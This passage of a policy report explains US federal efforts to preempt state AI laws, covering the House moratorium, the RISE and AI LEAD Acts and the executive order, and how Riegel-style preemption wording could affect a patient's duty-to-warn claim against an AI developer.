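In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years. According to PYMNTS, the ban covered rules on design, performance, liability and documentation. This made it much broader than the RISE Act's override, which is limited to liability when licensed professionals use a product. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

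President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws in December 2025, and the Justice Department now has a task force to challenge those laws in court. The White House released a legislative proposal in March 2026. GLACIS (2026), a compliance company, points out that only Congress or a court can override a state law, and neither had overridden Colorado's by June.

The effect of any federal override on the ordinary duty to warn would depend on its wording. In *Riegel*, the case about a heart catheter, the Supreme Court held that a ban on state "requirements" could block injury claims as well as state regulations. If Congress used similar language for AI, the triage patient might lose her claim even if no federal law had required the developer to tell anyone about the dark images. An override limited to statutes written specifically for AI would block Colorado's disclosure rules but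 not her claim.

Neither Senate bill has moved far. BillTrack50 lists nothing for the AI LEAD Act after its referral to the Judiciary Committee in September 2025, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* page shows that bill still in the Commerce Committee. Both will lapse unless this Congress passes them before it ends on January 3, 2027. Durbin and Lummis are retiring from the Senate, so other senators would have to take up their proposals.
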